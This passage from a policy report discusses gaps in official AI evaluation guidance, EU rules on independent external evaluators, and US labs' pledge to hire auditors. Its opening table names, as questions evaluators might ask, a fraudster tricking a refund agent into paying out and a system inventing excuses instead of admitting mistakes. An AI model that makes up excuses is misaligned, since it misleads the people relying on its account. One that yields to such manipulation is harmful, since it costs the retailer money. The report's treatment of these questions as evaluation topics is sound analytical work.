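| Left out of the guidance | What the retailer would want to know |
|---|---|
| Agents | Does the system look up the right order and record the refund correctly? |
| Red-teaming | Can a fraudster trick it into paying out? |
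| Behavioural tendencies | How often does it invent an excuse instead of admitting a mistake? |
| Expert assessment | Would an experienced complaints handler be satisfied with its work? |
| Studies of human uplift | Do staff resolve complaints better with its help? |

The network says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers elsewhere for several of these topics. It recommends combining automated tests with other methods. But the guidance does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, so it would not help the employer write its 500 pairs of CVs or decide how large a gap in rank is acceptable. It also sets no priorities for evaluators who lack the resources to do everything. It does not apply to the hospital's tumour classifier, because the classifier is not a language model.

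The most detailed official guidance therefore covers the part of trustworthiness that is easiest to evaluate automatically. Evaluators have much less guidance for assessing whether people can oversee a system, whether it treats people fairly in practice, or whether anyone is held accountable for its mistakes.

### Who counts as a qualified, independent evaluator?

Companies that sign the Code of Practice normally have to bring in outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. They need expertise in the risk and experience in evaluating models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to access. For evaluation teams in general, the code suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, having developed a widely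 used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its new model is no riskier than one that has already qualified as a safe point of comparison. The second is when it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could matter a lot if qualified evaluators are scarce.

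The code also forbids companies from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission. If companies comply, this should help keep secret test items out of training data.

Financial independence is hard to define. An evaluator that does one paid job for a developer may not depend on it, while one that gets 80% of its income from the developer almost certainly does. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026, and that the experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The report, published in October, gives the AI Office's current views,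 which may change. The Commission did not intend the workshop to cover requirements for the Act's scientific panel or for experts it may appoint itself.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors under an agreement with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The Jerusalem Post covers the companies' meeting with officials in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

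*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the control standards. An audit of controls also differs from an evaluation of a model, because an auditor could confirm that staff followed every safety procedure without finding out how often the model helps with a cyberattack.

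Some auditors want rules for their own profession. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, sees a loophole in the agreement and asks who will audit the AI auditors. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers could gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. Still, the concern is reasonable, because a developer that wants a clean report has little reason to pay more for a stricter audit.

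Shortly before the companies signed the agreement, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveyed other American plans for outside assessment in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. The center, a non-profit, thinks that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and contribute a wider range of expertise. But it warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Rules on independence cannot solve this problem, because an auditor with no ties to the vendor of a CV ranker could still test only the effect of names and miss the penalty for career breaks.
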